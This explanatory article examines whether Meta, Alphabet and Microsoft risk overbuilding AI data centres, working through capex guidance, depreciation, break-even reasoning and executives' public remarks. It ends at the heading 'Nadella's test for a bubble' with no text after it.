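# Zuckerberg, Pichai and Nadella on the risk of overbuilding for AI

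## What the three companies spend, and what overbuilding would mean

Meta, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Amazon are the largest builders of data centres that train and run AI models. Investors call companies that operate on this scale hyperscalers, and the computing capacity they build for AI is called compute. Since 2024, chief executives Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have all publicly acknowledged that the industry may build too much. Zuckerberg has said Meta could misspend enormous sums, while Pichai and Nadella have spoken of excess in the market as a whole. Their companies have still kept increasing their spending. Together, the three spent about $280 billion on data centres, chips and other equipment in 2025. They expect to spend up to $520 billion in 2026, according to company figures collected at the end of October in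 *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

A building programme can look healthy in a company's profits and alarming in its cash flow, so whether the companies are spending too much depends partly on which figure you use.

### Capex, depreciation and free cash flow

Millbrook Compute, an invented company, rents computing capacity to laboratories. In January it spends $30 million to put up a building and $60 million to fill it with servers. The $90 million is its capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on assets that last for years, as opposed to wages or electricity. If Millbrook's managers had told investors beforehand to expect between $80 million and $95 million, that range would have been its capex guidance. Guidance isn't binding, and companies revise it, usually on the quarterly earnings call, where executives present results and take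 questions from analysts.

In the first year, customers pay Millbrook $36 million, and power and staff cost $16 million, leaving $20 million of cash from operations. Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capex, is minus $70 million.

Millbrook still reports a profit because its accountants spread the $90 million over several years. They divide each asset's cost over its useful life, the number of years the company expects to use the asset. Servers with a six-year life cost $10 million a year, and a building with a fifteen-year life costs $2 million. This yearly charge of $12 million is called depreciation, and it leaves a profit of $8 million before interest and tax.

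Depreciation lags well behind capex at Alphabet. In the third quarter of 2026 its capex rose 114% from a year earlier, to $51.4 billion, while depreciation rose 49%, to $8.4 billion, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Most of the cost of what Alphabet is now building has therefore not yet reduced its profits. The same is largely true of Microsoft, which also spreads the cost of its servers over six years. In January 2026 Microsoft told investors that higher memory chip prices would raise capex but would reduce its cloud margins only gradually, because the cost is spread in this way.

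### Busy machines can still be too many

Overbuilding means installing more capacity than a company can use or sell at a price that covers its cost. The excess machines may sit idle, but a company can also overbuild with every machine busy if the machines don't earn back what they cost.

Millbrook has to earn $72 million over six years to cover its depreciation. At the opening price, it earns $120 million. But if its rivals build too and the price of compute falls by a third after the first year, its annual revenue drops to $24 million while its annual costs stay at $16 million. It then earns $8 million instead of $20 million in each of the five remaining years. The six-year total is $60 million, which is $12 million less than it needs, even though every server runs at full load throughout.

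Late demand can do the same damage even if prices don't fall. If customers arrive three years late, the servers have only three earning years left, at $20 million each, and the total is again $60 million. This generously assumes that idle servers cost nothing to keep. The building still has twelve years of use left when the first customer arrives. A powered shell, meaning a finished building with electricity and cooling but no chips, therefore loses less of its useful life to a delay than chips do. So the mix of spending matters as well as the total, and Microsoft's mix has moved towards the assets that wear out fastest. Converge Digest put short-lived assets, chiefly processors, at roughly half of Microsoft's capex in the third quarter of 2025. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* put the share at about three-quarters a year later. Microsoft now has to recover a larger share of its capex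 within about six years.

The six-year lifespan is an estimate. Nadella argued on the January 2026 call that Microsoft uses software to run even the latest models on its ageing machines, which would extend the time they earn money. If customers insist on the newest chips after four years, that time could instead be shorter than six years. A shortage of compute this quarter doesn't show that the spending will pay off, because the companies have to keep selling the capacity of machines bought today at a good enough price for years.

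### Building for oneself and building to rent

For most of this period Meta used its data centres for its own products, to select what appears in Facebook and Instagram feeds, place advertisements, run its AI assistant and train its models. Without outside customers paying by the hour, there is no rental price to help check whether a particular building earns back its cost. The return has to come from extra advertising revenue or a new product that people want, and outsiders will struggle to tell how much of either came from the new chips.

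Alphabet and Microsoft also build for themselves, but they rent out capacity through their cloud businesses, Google Cloud and Azure. Pichai said in July, on Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), that AI investment serves Search and YouTube while also driving growth in Cloud. At Microsoft the two uses compete for capacity. Amy Hood, the company's chief financial officer, said in January 2026 that Microsoft first supplies its own Copilot assistants, then its researchers, and that Azure's customers get the remainder. Azure grew 39%, but Hood said its growth would have passed 40% if it had received all the graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) that came online in the previous two quarters. Azure's growth therefore depends partly on how Microsoft allocates capacity, and investors who compare Azure revenue with total capex are leaving out part of what the capex bought.

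Renting out computing capacity brings in customer contracts, which Meta doesn't get for the capacity it uses itself. Microsoft's commercial backlog, the revenue that customers have contracted for but Microsoft has not yet delivered, stood at $677 billion at the end of September 2026, according to its earnings release *FY27 Q1*. Some of these contracts move the risk of idle machines from the provider to the customer. The AI company Anthropic has committed to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for compute by May 2033 whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Anthropic's share prospectus, cited by Herrera (2026) in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*.

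How far a backlog protects a company that rents out computing capacity is debatable. On the January call, Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, pointed out that Microsoft's contracts ran for two and a half years on average, compared with six years for a server. Hood replied that short contracts for office software pull the average down, and that Microsoft had already sold many of its GPUs for their entire useful life, including those for some of its largest customers. That is a good answer on duration, but it doesn't address whether the customers can pay, and OpenAI alone then accounted for about 45% of the backlog. Meta does not face that risk, but if it builds more than its products need, it has no contracts to fall back on and must find a use for the surplus or a buyer.

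### Guidance and spending, 2024 to 2026

The table gives each company's own figures in billions of dollars. The months are those of the earnings calls, except where marked.

| Company | Year | Guidance | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2024 | Feb 2024: 30–37; Apr: 35–40; Jul: 37–40; Oct: 38–40 | 39.2 |
| Meta | 2025 | Jan 2025: 60–65; Apr: 64–72; Jul: 66–72; Oct: 70–72 | 72.2 |
| Meta | 2026 | Jan 2026: 115–135; Apr: 125–145; Jul: 130–145; Oct: 135–145 | unfinished |
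| Alphabet | 2024 | Apr and Jul 2024: roughly 12 or more per quarter | 52.5 |
| Alphabet | 2025 | Feb and Apr 2025: about 75; Jul: about 85; Oct: 91–93 | 91.4 |
| Alphabet | 2026 | Feb 2026: 175–185; by Oct: 195–205 | 132.0 to end of September |
| Microsoft | Fiscal 2025 (July 2024 to June 2025) | Jan 2025: about 80, for AI data centres only (company statement, not a call) | about 88, all capex |
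| Microsoft | Fiscal 2026 (July 2025 to June 2026) | Oct 2025: an increase, no total given | about 145 |
| Microsoft | Calendar 2026 | Apr 2026: about 190; Jul: about 175; Oct: about 170 | 118.1 to end of September |

Microsoft's figures in these rows are not directly comparable with Meta's and Alphabet's, because its fiscal year ends in June and its fiscal 2025 shares only six months with their 2025. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Microsoft's April forecast of $190 billion for calendar 2026 was 61% above the year before, which implies about $118 billion for calendar 2025. Microsoft spent as much as that in the first nine months of 2026.

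Leases make the three companies' capex figures harder to compare. Accountants treat a finance lease much like a purchase on credit and an operating lease as rent. Microsoft (2026) adds the full value of a finance lease to its capex in the quarter when the lease begins, as Hood explained in April. Meta counts only the principal it repays on such leases during the year. Alphabet's figure is the cash it paid for property and equipment. Three companies with identical buildings could therefore report three different totals, none of which would include operating leases. The measures can also differ within one company. For the third quarter of 2026, AlphaSense listed Microsoft's capex at $45.2 billion and the cash it paid for property and equipment at $39.4 billion. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus the cash figure, so subtracting Microsoft's headline capex instead would give the wrong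 result.

Even so, neither Meta nor Alphabet lowered its guidance for any year in the table. In both 2024 and 2025, Meta spent about 16% more than the midpoint of its first range for the year. Its 2025 spending also slightly exceeded its last range, which it had set with two months to go. Alphabet kept its 2025 figure at $75 billion in April, then spent 22% more than that. The revisions for 2026 have been smaller, raising the midpoint by 12% for Meta and 11% for Alphabet. Meta has kept the top of its 2026 range at $145 billion since April. In October it raised only the bottom, a change that Gerut (2026) called a slight tweak in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

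The revisions within a year are small compared with the increases from one year to the next. Meta's spending rose 84% in 2025 and would nearly double again at the middle of its current range. Alphabet's rose 74% and would more than double anywhere in its current range. Alphabet now spends about four times the $13 billion a quarter it was spending in July 2024, when an analyst asked Pichai on the company's call whether the industry might be "overbuilt" within a year.

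Of the three companies, only Microsoft has lowered a spending figure. It has done so twice, and neither cut amounts to a retreat. In July 2026 it extended the useful life of its buildings from 15 to 25 years (Microsoft, 2026). American accounting rules generally class a lease as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's remaining life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year building's life but only three-fifths of a 25-year building's, so many future data centre leases will be classed as operating leases, which do not count towards capex. This change lowered Microsoft's capex guidance from $190 billion to $175 billion. Hood said its investment plans for the year were otherwise unchanged.

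The October cut of $5 billion did reflect lower spending in 2026, but the cause was late deliveries. Microsoft had told investors to expect more than $50 billion of capex in the third quarter but recorded $45.2 billion. Hood said capacity ordered from outside suppliers was running late, according to *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长*, 钛媒体's Chinese report of the call. She expected capex growth to speed up in the first half of 2027, partly because the delayed capacity would arrive then. With the $15 billion of reclassified leases added back, Microsoft's 2026 total would be about $185 billion, 57% more than in 2025.

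Some of the increase covers higher prices rather than more compute. SiliconANGLE reported that analysts had expected Microsoft to forecast $154.6 billion for 2026. The $190 billion Microsoft announced in April included about $25 billion, roughly an eighth of the total, for the higher cost of memory chips and other components. Higher prices increase the risk of overbuilding because each machine has to bring in more revenue to repay its cost.

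## Zuckerberg: being late costs more than misspending

Zuckerberg made his fullest case for building ahead of demand on 18 September 2025, when the journalist Alex Heath interviewed him for the Access podcast episode *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence*. He told Heath it was "quite possible" that AI was a bubble, as Molla reported in *Zuckerberg*, but he thought Meta should spend heavily anyway.

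Zuckerberg began with railways and the fibre-optic cables of the dot-com years. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* reproduces his argument that the people who built both were chasing something valuable, and usually more valuable than they realised. But they took on too much debt, and many of the companies went out of business when they hit a temporary setback, such as an economic shock or a couple of years of weak demand. So a technology can succeed while the companies that paid for its infrastructure fail. Zuckerberg called a similar collapse in AI "definitely a possibility" (Lazarus, 2025, *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*), but added that it might not happen if models kept improving and demand kept growing.

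He did not think Meta would fail in a collapse. OpenAI and Anthropic had to keep raising money in conditions they didn't control, he said, while Meta's survival did not depend on AI. Meta has borrowed a good deal since then. At the end of September 2025, it had $44.4 billion in cash and securities and $28.8 billion of debt, according to *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). Nine months later it had $90.3 billion and $83.7 billion, according to *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). The amount by which these holdings exceeded its debt fell from $15.6 billion to $6.6 billion.

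Nobody knows when superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people, will arrive. Zuckerberg said that if it is possible in three years and Meta has built as if it would take five, Meta will be "out of position" on what he expects to be the most important technology in history. He said "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but he thought the risk of building too slowly was higher (Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*).

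He had made much the same argument to Bloomberg's Emily Chang in July 2024. NBC DFW quoted him as seeing a "meaningful chance" that many companies were overbuilding and would look back on having spent "some number of billions" more than they had to. He still called their choice rational, because a company that fell behind would be out of position for the next 10 to 15 years. In 2025, between the two interviews, he told Stripe's co-founder John Collison in *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg* that a bubble would be expensive but not necessarily "the end of the world". His argument barely changed over those fourteen months, but the sum he was prepared to see wasted grew from "some number of billions" to a couple of hundred billion dollars. That is roughly what Meta will have spent on capex in 2025 and 2026 together if its spending lands in the middle of its current guidance.

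That sum can't be compared directly with Zuckerberg's pledge two weeks before the podcast, which covers some ordinary running costs as well as capex. At a White House dinner, he said Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. A microphone then picked up his apology to President Trump for not being sure which number Trump wanted. Smith reported that Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, later described the figure as the "total envelope" of the company's American investment plans. It includes data centres and other infrastructure, domestic business operations and new hires.

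### The break-even probability

Zuckerberg's argument is a comparison of two mistakes, and it can be written as a small calculation. Suppose Meta builds fast and superintelligence comes late. It loses L, the money it wasted on capacity it didn't need. Suppose instead that it builds slowly and superintelligence comes early. It loses V, the value of the position it missed. If p is the chance of an early arrival, building fast has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L, and building slowly has an expected loss of p × V. Building fast is the better choice when

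p > L / (L + V).

If L is $200 billion, based on Zuckerberg's phrase, and V is $1 trillion, the threshold is 200/1,200, or one in six. So Meta could be right to build for an early arrival even if it thought one unlikely.

These values are illustrative. Zuckerberg gave no figure for V, and the answer depends heavily on it. If V were $2 trillion, a one in eleven chance would be enough, but if V were only $200 billion, Meta would need a better than even chance. Someone who believes the prize is almost unlimited can use this reasoning to justify almost any amount of spending.

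The chance p also covers only cases in which superintelligence arrives soon enough for the faster schedule to matter. If it arrives in ten years, or never, Meta gains nothing from having built for its arrival in three. The formula also treats building as a yes-or-no choice, when Meta has to decide how much to build. The first $50 billion of extra capacity might remove most of the danger of being late, and the last $50 billion hardly any. Zuckerberg's argument supports building more than a cautious forecast would suggest, but it doesn't establish how much more.

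### Rational for each company, too much for all

Suppose five companies face the same figures, and each puts the chance of an early arrival at one in four. That is above one in six, so all five build. There is then a three in four chance that superintelligence comes late and the industry has misspent $1 trillion, even though no company miscalculated. A company that foresaw this would still have little reason to hold back, because doing so would remove only a fifth of the surplus and leave it the only one out of position if superintelligence came early.

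The example also assumes that every company would get the whole of V. If only one of the five can lead and each has an equal chance, building is worth a fifth as much to each. The threshold then rises from one in six to one in two, and at odds of one in four none of them should build. They may all still build if each rates its own chances well above one in five, though they can't all be right.

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, called this pattern a "cycle of competitive escalation" in July 2024. He wrote that the large cloud companies saw AI as a threat as well as an opportunity, and couldn't risk waiting. When Zuckerberg and Pichai spoke that month about the danger of underinvesting, Cahn took it as confirmation that game theory and fear of missing out were driving capex, rather than actual revenue and usage, NBC DFW reported. Cahn's conclusion goes further than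 what Zuckerberg said. A company can fear being late and also have plenty of work for its machines, and Zuckerberg has since said both are true of Meta. But Cahn identified a real weakness in the defence that everyone is acting rationally, which is that rational companies can still produce a glut. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar point in December 2025, in remarks that Kiplinger collected. He said companies risk overextending when the timing of the economic value is uncertain, and that competition adds to the pressure.

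### Using the surplus at home, or waiting

Zuckerberg's case is stronger if Meta can recover some of the money after a wrong guess, because that makes L smaller. On Meta's October 2025 earnings call, he explained how it could. Meta would "aggressively front-load" its building to prepare for the most optimistic timelines. If superintelligence took longer, it would use the spare compute in its existing business, and it could also sell capacity to outsiders. In the very worst case, it would have built a couple of years too early. It would then slow construction, accept "some loss and depreciation", and grow into what it had. Meta's shares still plunged on worries that the investments wouldn't pay off, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025).

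The existing business is the fallback with the most evidence behind it. Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta kept building to what it thought was an aggressive assumption and then finding that it wanted still more compute. He described the apps and the advertising system as running in a "compute-starved state", because Meta was diverting so much capacity to research. Li gave an example of what more compute could do: a new model for choosing advertisements, which used more of it than earlier models, had raised conversions on Instagram by more than 2% in testing. (A conversion is a purchase or other action that the advertiser wants.)

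It is unclear whether advertising could absorb a surplus of $200 billion. Spread over six years, the life Microsoft assumes for its servers, that is about $33 billion of depreciation a year. Meta's advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $59.4 billion, or about $238 billion at an annual rate. The spare machines would have to keep that revenue about 14% higher for all six years just to cover their depreciation, before Meta paid for electricity. Advertising revenue did grow 27% that quarter, but Meta also credited user growth, better economic conditions and exchange rates. The 14% would have to come on top of the growth Meta would have had without the extra machines.

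Building too early wastes only part of the investment if demand arrives after a short delay. If $200 billion of servers with six-year lives stood idle for two years, Meta would lose a third of their working life, or about $67 billion. With that as L, and V still at $1 trillion, the break-even chance falls from one in six to one in sixteen. This assumes that the servers earn as much per year as planned once demand arrives, even though they would then compete with newer chips.

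Meta has arranged its later plans around this fallback. Li said in July 2026 that the company was trying to maximise its capacity for 2026 and 2027, which it was confident it would use. For 2028 and beyond, it was securing land, power and buildings, and would decide about chips later. That limits the damage from a slump in 2028, but does much less to limit losses on the chips Meta is buying now.

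### Selling compute

In October 2025 Zuckerberg said that outsiders asked almost every week whether Meta would sell them computing capacity or offer an API, a connection through which other companies' software can use its models. Meta had done neither, he said, but could if it overbuilt. At the shareholder meeting on 27 May 2026 he said that selling compute was "definitely on the table". He still described it as an option if Meta felt it had overbuilt, and said that having the option was part of what gave the company confidence to invest, according to Axios' *Meta stock soars as Mark Zuckerberg explores cloud business*.

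Five weeks later, on 1 July, Bloomberg reported that Meta was forming a cloud business to sell access to AI models and perhaps raw computing capacity. The plans were still in development and could change, according to The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026). Meta's shares rose nearly 9% that day. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and has Meta as one of its biggest customers, fell almost 14%. Investors seem to have cared more about the chance that Meta would find buyers for its compute than about its reasons for seeking them.

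Zuckerberg soon said that selling compute made sense, but that it didn't mean Meta had overbuilt or had capacity to spare. He knew of nobody in the industry who thought they had too much, and Meta was using everything it had, according to *扎克伯格：Meta算力没有过剩* (2026), by the Chinese news agency 财联社. The following week, *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic might become a customer. On the earnings call of 29 July, Zuckerberg still spoke only of "potentially" selling compute directly, although he said Meta had many offers at well above what it had paid. By then Meta had launched a public API for Muse Spark 1.1, one of its own models, and was offering businesses AI agents that answer their customers.

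In May, selling capacity was a way for Meta to deal with a surplus it might have one day. By July, Meta was considering selling capacity it said it was fully using, because other companies would pay so much for it.

This may be a sensible hedge, and Meta's purchases support that reading. *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta signed deals with Crusoe in June for about 1.6 gigawatts of computing power. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg confirms Meta is eyeing an AI cloud business* reports that it has also committed some $35 billion to CoreWeave. A company with idle machines would be unlikely to buy more computing power. When Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked on the July call why Meta was buying compute while it considered selling some, Zuckerberg answered that there was "nowhere near enough" for all the demand. He wanted a mix of immediate income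 and long-term projects, and thought it would be foolish to sell all of Meta's compute for a short-term profit.

Alternatively, Meta's own demand may be weaker than Zuckerberg suggests. If Meta is short of compute, every machine it rents out is one that its researchers or its advertising system must do without, so renting makes sense only if the customer pays more than the machine would earn inside Meta. A premium over the purchase price doesn't show that. If Meta starts selling on a large scale, it would mean the company expects to earn less from using that capacity itself than outsiders will pay. The machines need not have been idle, but such sales would be hard to reconcile with a long list of highly profitable internal uses.

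The evidence up to July favours the hedge as the explanation, because Meta was still contracting for capacity and had not committed to selling any. But it may be a poor hedge, because the offers Zuckerberg described came during a shortage. If superintelligence is late and Meta has too much compute, its rivals will probably have too much as well, and the premium will disappear when Meta needs to sell. Mark Douglas, who runs the advertising technology company MNTN, called the plan a "detour" in Gioino's *Meta’s cloud compute dreams* (2026). He said that few companies can use raw data centre capacity, and that Meta would compete with Amazon, Google and Microsoft if it offered a fuller cloud service.

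Meta could protect itself against overbuilding by leasing out compute on long contracts now, while compute is scarce. But it would then have less for its own use if superintelligence came early, which is the scenario it says it is building for.

### Spending and position

The argument also assumes that a company with enough compute will be in position when superintelligence arrives. Meta's record gives some reason to doubt this. Meta spent $111 billion on capex in 2024 and 2025, and a further $66 billion between April and September 2026, though not all of it on AI. Yet only in October 2026 did it launch Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model", meaning one of the most capable of its time (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Anthropic had frontier models well before Meta did, and it rents computing capacity from companies such as Microsoft.

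Compute clearly matters, since Anthropic is committing tens of billions of dollars to it, but owning a great deal of it was not enough for Meta. On the July call, Zuckerberg explained the delay in terms of research. A lab trains small models first and works up to larger ones, and Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds the Muse models, was then little more than a year old.

His supporters could fairly reply that the new group reached the frontier quickly because Meta already had the machines. But if Meta could start late and catch up in about a year and a half, being late did less damage than he assumes, and V should be smaller. Zuckerberg could answer that superintelligence will be different and that a company that misses it won't get a second chance. He may be right, but Meta's experience so far is not evidence of that.

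Suppose the extra compute has only an even chance of securing Meta's position if superintelligence comes early. The expected benefit of building fast is then halved, and the break-even chance rises from one in six to two in seven.

Zuckerberg said in October that Meta's investments were "paying off". Veiga reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the personal AI agent that Meta launched in August. Sign-ups don't show how much people use the agent or what they will pay for it. Zuckerberg told analysts that he planned to make Muse ten times as efficient in its use of compute within a year and hoped for large profits within several years, according to *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. Each task would then cost less to run, and Meta would need less compute for Muse than it does now unless people gave the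 agent ten times as much work.

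## Pichai and Nadella: excess in the market, shortage in their own data centres

Like Zuckerberg, Pichai thought that building too little was a worse mistake than building too much. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, Ross Sandler, an analyst at Barclays, suggested that the hyperscalers had been short of capacity a year earlier and might have too much a year later. He asked what return Alphabet expected on its AI spending. Pichai replied that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting for us here", according to Alphabet's transcript, but gave no forecast or figure. He said that if the company did build too much, the infrastructure was "widely useful for us" and had a long useful life, so Alphabet could put it to other uses and work through the surplus.

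This claim was about Alphabet, which, unlike a company with a single product, can use spare machines in Search, YouTube or Google Cloud. A wrong forecast for one of them therefore need not leave the machines idle.

The point about long lives is weaker because servers wear out much sooner than buildings. Ruth Porat, then Alphabet's chief financial officer, said on the same call that servers were the largest part of its capex, followed by data centres. A mistake would also cost more now. A tenth of Alphabet's quarterly capex was $1.3 billion then and $5.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet had $60.8 billion of free cash flow to absorb an error over the year to June 2024, but its free cash flow was negative in the third quarter of 2026.

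Speaking about the whole market in an interview that the BBC published on 18 November 2025, Pichai said the industry can "overshoot" in investment cycles like this one. He said the internet drew "a lot of excess investment" and still turned out to be profound, and he expected AI to be the same. He called the moment "both rational" and marked by "elements of irrationality". The BBC's *Google boss warns 'no company is going to be immune'* leaves the rational part out of its headline and the summary line beneath it, which makes his warning sound starker than it was.

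His two statements are compatible, since companies that are each right to build can still produce a glut together, but the second qualifies the first. In 2024 Pichai described a surplus that Alphabet could use up at its own pace. In 2025 he said that if the bubble burst, no company would be immune, "including us". Like Meta, Alphabet would then have the most spare machines to rent out just as prices were falling.

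Pichai thought Alphabet would still withstand a fall better than others because it owns the "full stack", from chips and YouTube's data to AI models and research. The advantage is clearest in chips. In a November 2025 interview with Nadella, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put equipment at 75% of the total cost of a data centre, and the chipmaker Nvidia's margin on it at 75%. On those figures, up to $56 of every $100 spent on a data centre could go to Nvidia as margin. The real share is lower because Nvidia doesn't make all the equipment, and Alphabet's saving is smaller still because it has to pay to design and manufacture its own chips. Even so, a company with cheaper chips can break even at a price of compute that would leave its rivals with a loss.

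Nadella objected in the same interview that a company that makes its own chips needs its own models to keep them in use, or it must subsidise someone else's demand. He also thought it dangerous to design infrastructure around one model, because a single research breakthrough elsewhere could make the design obsolete. So owning the full stack lowers the cost of Alphabet's machines but ties more of their value to the success of its own models.

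### A glut would suit a tenant

Nadella had predicted too much building nine months earlier, in February 2025. "There will be overbuild," he told Patel in *Satya Nadella*. He said everyone had heard that AI needed more energy and compute, and that countries as well as companies would race to supply them. He was "thrilled" that Microsoft would be leasing a lot of capacity in 2027 and 2028, because he thought the construction could only bring prices down.

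Microsoft builds some of its data centres and rents others. If other companies build too much, the rent it pays falls. But the price it can charge Azure's customers will probably fall too, which would reduce the return on the data centres it already owns. A glut would therefore help Microsoft only if it had left enough of its capacity to rent later, at the lower price.

Nadella expected cheaper computing to attract new customers. He recalled that Microsoft had sold little of its database software in India when customers had to run their own servers, but that its cloud business there had since grown far bigger. This is a good reason to expect a glut to end, but it is less reassuring for a company that built at the top of the market and has to wait for demand to catch up.

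Patel asked why Microsoft didn't spend $800 billion instead of $80 billion if AI might make the world economy grow by 10% a year. He added that nobody had built the railways on the strength of existing ticket sales. Nadella replied, "There was a lot of money lost." He said supply and demand "have to map" in the end, and that he used Microsoft's revenue from running models for customers to judge how far ahead it could safely build. In November he said more specifically that Microsoft would budget for research compute as it did for other research, and that demand would determine the rest. Microsoft could build ahead of demand, but only with a plan that didn't go "completely off kilter".

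It is too early to judge his forecast for 2027 and 2028. Capacity had not become cheap by July 2026, when Zuckerberg reported that Meta was getting offers for its compute well above what it had paid.

### Why Microsoft gave up sites

In the month of that interview, Microsoft seemed to be acting on the forecast. On 21 February 2025, analysts at the brokerage TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled American leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts" of data centre capacity, which the industry measures by the power a site can draw. The analysts had also learned that Microsoft had let agreements for more than a gigawatt on larger sites expire and had walked away from several deals of about 100 megawatts each, according to *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025). In March they raised their estimate to 2 gigawatts across the United States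 and Europe, including projects Microsoft had only postponed, the trade publication DCD reported in *Microsoft cancels up to 2GW of data center projects, says TD Cowen* (2025).

TD Cowen's analysts first suggested that Microsoft might have too much capacity, but stressed that this was their interpretation. Three days later they linked the pullback to OpenAI's shift towards other suppliers, including Oracle. In January, Microsoft had agreed to let OpenAI use rival clouds, but had kept a right of first refusal on OpenAI's new business. Microsoft said only that it might "strategically pace or adjust" its building in some areas, and that it still planned to spend more than $80 billion that fiscal year. It spent about $88 billion.

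The two explanations are compatible. If OpenAI took its growth elsewhere, Microsoft would have had more sites than it needed, even in a market that was short of them. Google took over some of the capacity abroad and Meta some in the United States, according to Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*. Microsoft's retreat is therefore weak evidence about whether the industry was overbuilding, because other companies picked up much of the capacity and still planned to fill it.

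Nadella gave his own account of the pause in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Dylan Patel, an analyst who tracks data centre construction and who joined the interview, dated the pause to the second half of 2024. He had expected Microsoft to have 12 to 13 gigawatts by 2028 and now expected about nine and a half. Nadella said Microsoft had not wanted to become a host for one company, meaning OpenAI, which would eventually build its own data centres. He also wanted capacity in more places, because European rules prevent Microsoft from sending some customers' data to Texas for processing.

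Dylan Patel objected that Microsoft could have built the missing three and a half gigawatts anyway and used them for Azure and its Copilot assistants. Nadella answered that he might want that capacity in India, Europe or the United Arab Emirates, and might want it later. The timing mattered because Nvidia had begun to replace its chips faster, and he didn't want to "get stuck for four or five years of depreciation on one generation".

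A company that needs 500 megawatts of chips within five years could buy them all in the first year. It would have plenty of capacity early, but its whole fleet would be old by the fifth year. If it bought 100 megawatts a year instead, it would have much less compute in the early years, but a fifth of its chips would be new in the fifth year, and it could stop buying if demand disappointed. Meta has accepted the risk of ending up with old chips, while Nadella says Microsoft has accepted the risk of having too little compute early on.

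Nadella said that later generations of Nvidia's chips would need very different amounts of power per rack, and different cooling. An empty powered shell keeps its value longer than a chip does, but one designed for this year's racks may need expensive changes before it can take those of 2028.

Nadella had an obvious interest in presenting the pause as a plan, since Microsoft was short of capacity by the time he explained it. But his argument about chips predated that explanation. He had already said in the February interview that Microsoft wanted to refresh its fleet every year. He also wanted to avoid depending on one customer, yet OpenAI still accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's backlog in January 2026. Microsoft's purchases since then may also be at odds with his caution about chips. If about three-quarters of its capex in the third quarter of 2026 went on short-lived assets, as AlphaSense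 reported, Microsoft spent some $34 billion on them in three months, much of it presumably on whichever generation of chips was then on sale.

### Chips with nowhere to plug them in

At the end of October 2025, Nadella and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared on the BG2 podcast. Its host, the investor Brad Gerstner, noted that Microsoft and Google had both just said their cloud businesses would have grown faster with more GPUs. Pichai spoke to the BBC about excess in the market less than three weeks later, so he was describing a boom in which Google could not meet all the demand for its cloud services.

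Gerstner said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saw almost no chance of a compute glut in the next two to three years, and assumed that his guests agreed. Nadella disagreed, saying that nobody could predict these cycles of supply and demand. His immediate problem was a shortage of power and of finished buildings ("warm shells") close to it, which left Microsoft with chips "sitting in inventory". Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* also reported the unused chips. Altman was certain that a glut would come, but couldn't say whether it was two years away or six.

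Microsoft had chips sitting in a warehouse while customers waited for them, because it had bought chips faster than it could prepare places to run them. Until Microsoft could run them, the chips earned nothing, and the release of newer chips drew closer.

Buildings take longer than chips because a factory can make a standard chip for any customer and ship it anywhere, while a powered shell has to be built on one particular site. The builder needs land and permits before construction starts, and then transformers, backup power and cooling before any server can run. A utility must also check whether its lines and power stations can carry a new load as large as a town's, and may have to build a substation or new lines, which need their own permits. Paying more can get a buyer chips sooner, but it doesn't shorten all of these steps. Once a building is ready, the rest is quick. Nadella said Microsoft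 needed about 90 days at its Atlanta site to go from taking delivery to running a real workload.

Companies can bypass the grid by generating electricity on site. Nadella said in January 2026 that this was possible to some extent in the United States, but not in many other countries, and that it wouldn't scale in the long term. He also warned that the industry would lose its "social permission" to use scarce energy if AI didn't improve things such as health and education. Later that year he said he was open to paying a dividend to people who live near data centres.

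A shortage of power gives some protection against a glut by limiting how much compute the industry can switch on, but the protection may be temporary. Suppose a data centre with power takes three years to build. Managers who see a shortage in 2025 order buildings that will open in 2028, and so do their rivals. These buildings don't relieve the shortage in 2026 or 2027, so the companies order more in those years. If demand stops growing in 2028, new buildings will keep opening until 2030, creating a surplus even though each order responded to a real shortage. Companies that have delayed buying the chips will lose less, but they will still have to pay for the buildings.

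Scarce power can also shorten the life of the chips already running. A company with spare electricity can add new chips and keep the old ones, but a company without it has to switch old chips off to make room. If the new chips do twice as much work per watt, every megawatt that goes to the old ones does half the work it could, so the company may scrap chips that still work well. Better software tends to extend their life. Nadella said in November that, for a given family of OpenAI's models, Microsoft had raised the output it got for the same money and power by five or ten times, and in some cases perhaps forty.

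### Nadella's test for a bubble

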